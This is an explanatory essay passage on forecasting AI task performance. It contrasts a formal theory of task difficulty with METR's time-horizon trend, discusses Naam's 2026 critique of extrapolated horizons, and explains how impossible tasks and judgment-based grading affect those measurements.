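A time horizon is a poor predictor of success on the order task. A person who spent five seconds on each entry would take about 42 minutes, and the fitted curve for GPT-5 gives a 72% chance of success at that length. But the person would need about the same time for every version of the log, while the theory predicts success in a single pass for some versions and failure for others. METR would probably not count this as a long task, because several people could split up the log and each look for the last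 status entry in their part. Unlike an average over many software tasks, the theory can identify which feature of a task will cause trouble.

The trend includes everything developers add to a model, such as tools, better training and longer reasoning. An analysis of a single pass would have left out the short program that a capable agent would probably use to solve the order task. It also could not have shown that horizons would grow from hours to a work week in about a year.

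Neither method helps much with work that lacks a clear rule or a checkable answer, because the theory needs a formal description of the task and METR's original tasks need a program that can score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on how well models handle employees' own tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. According to Faisal, the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

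Part of that gap could come from tasks that nobody could complete as stated, an objection Naam also discusses. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, with no change in the model's ability.

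METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Because there are so few of these tasks, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

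The order task would belong in this group if the log consisted of customers' emails and the shop's staff disagreed about which ones counted as cancellations. A forecaster would then have to ask several employees to label the same logs before testing the model, because an error rate means little until people agree on what an error is.
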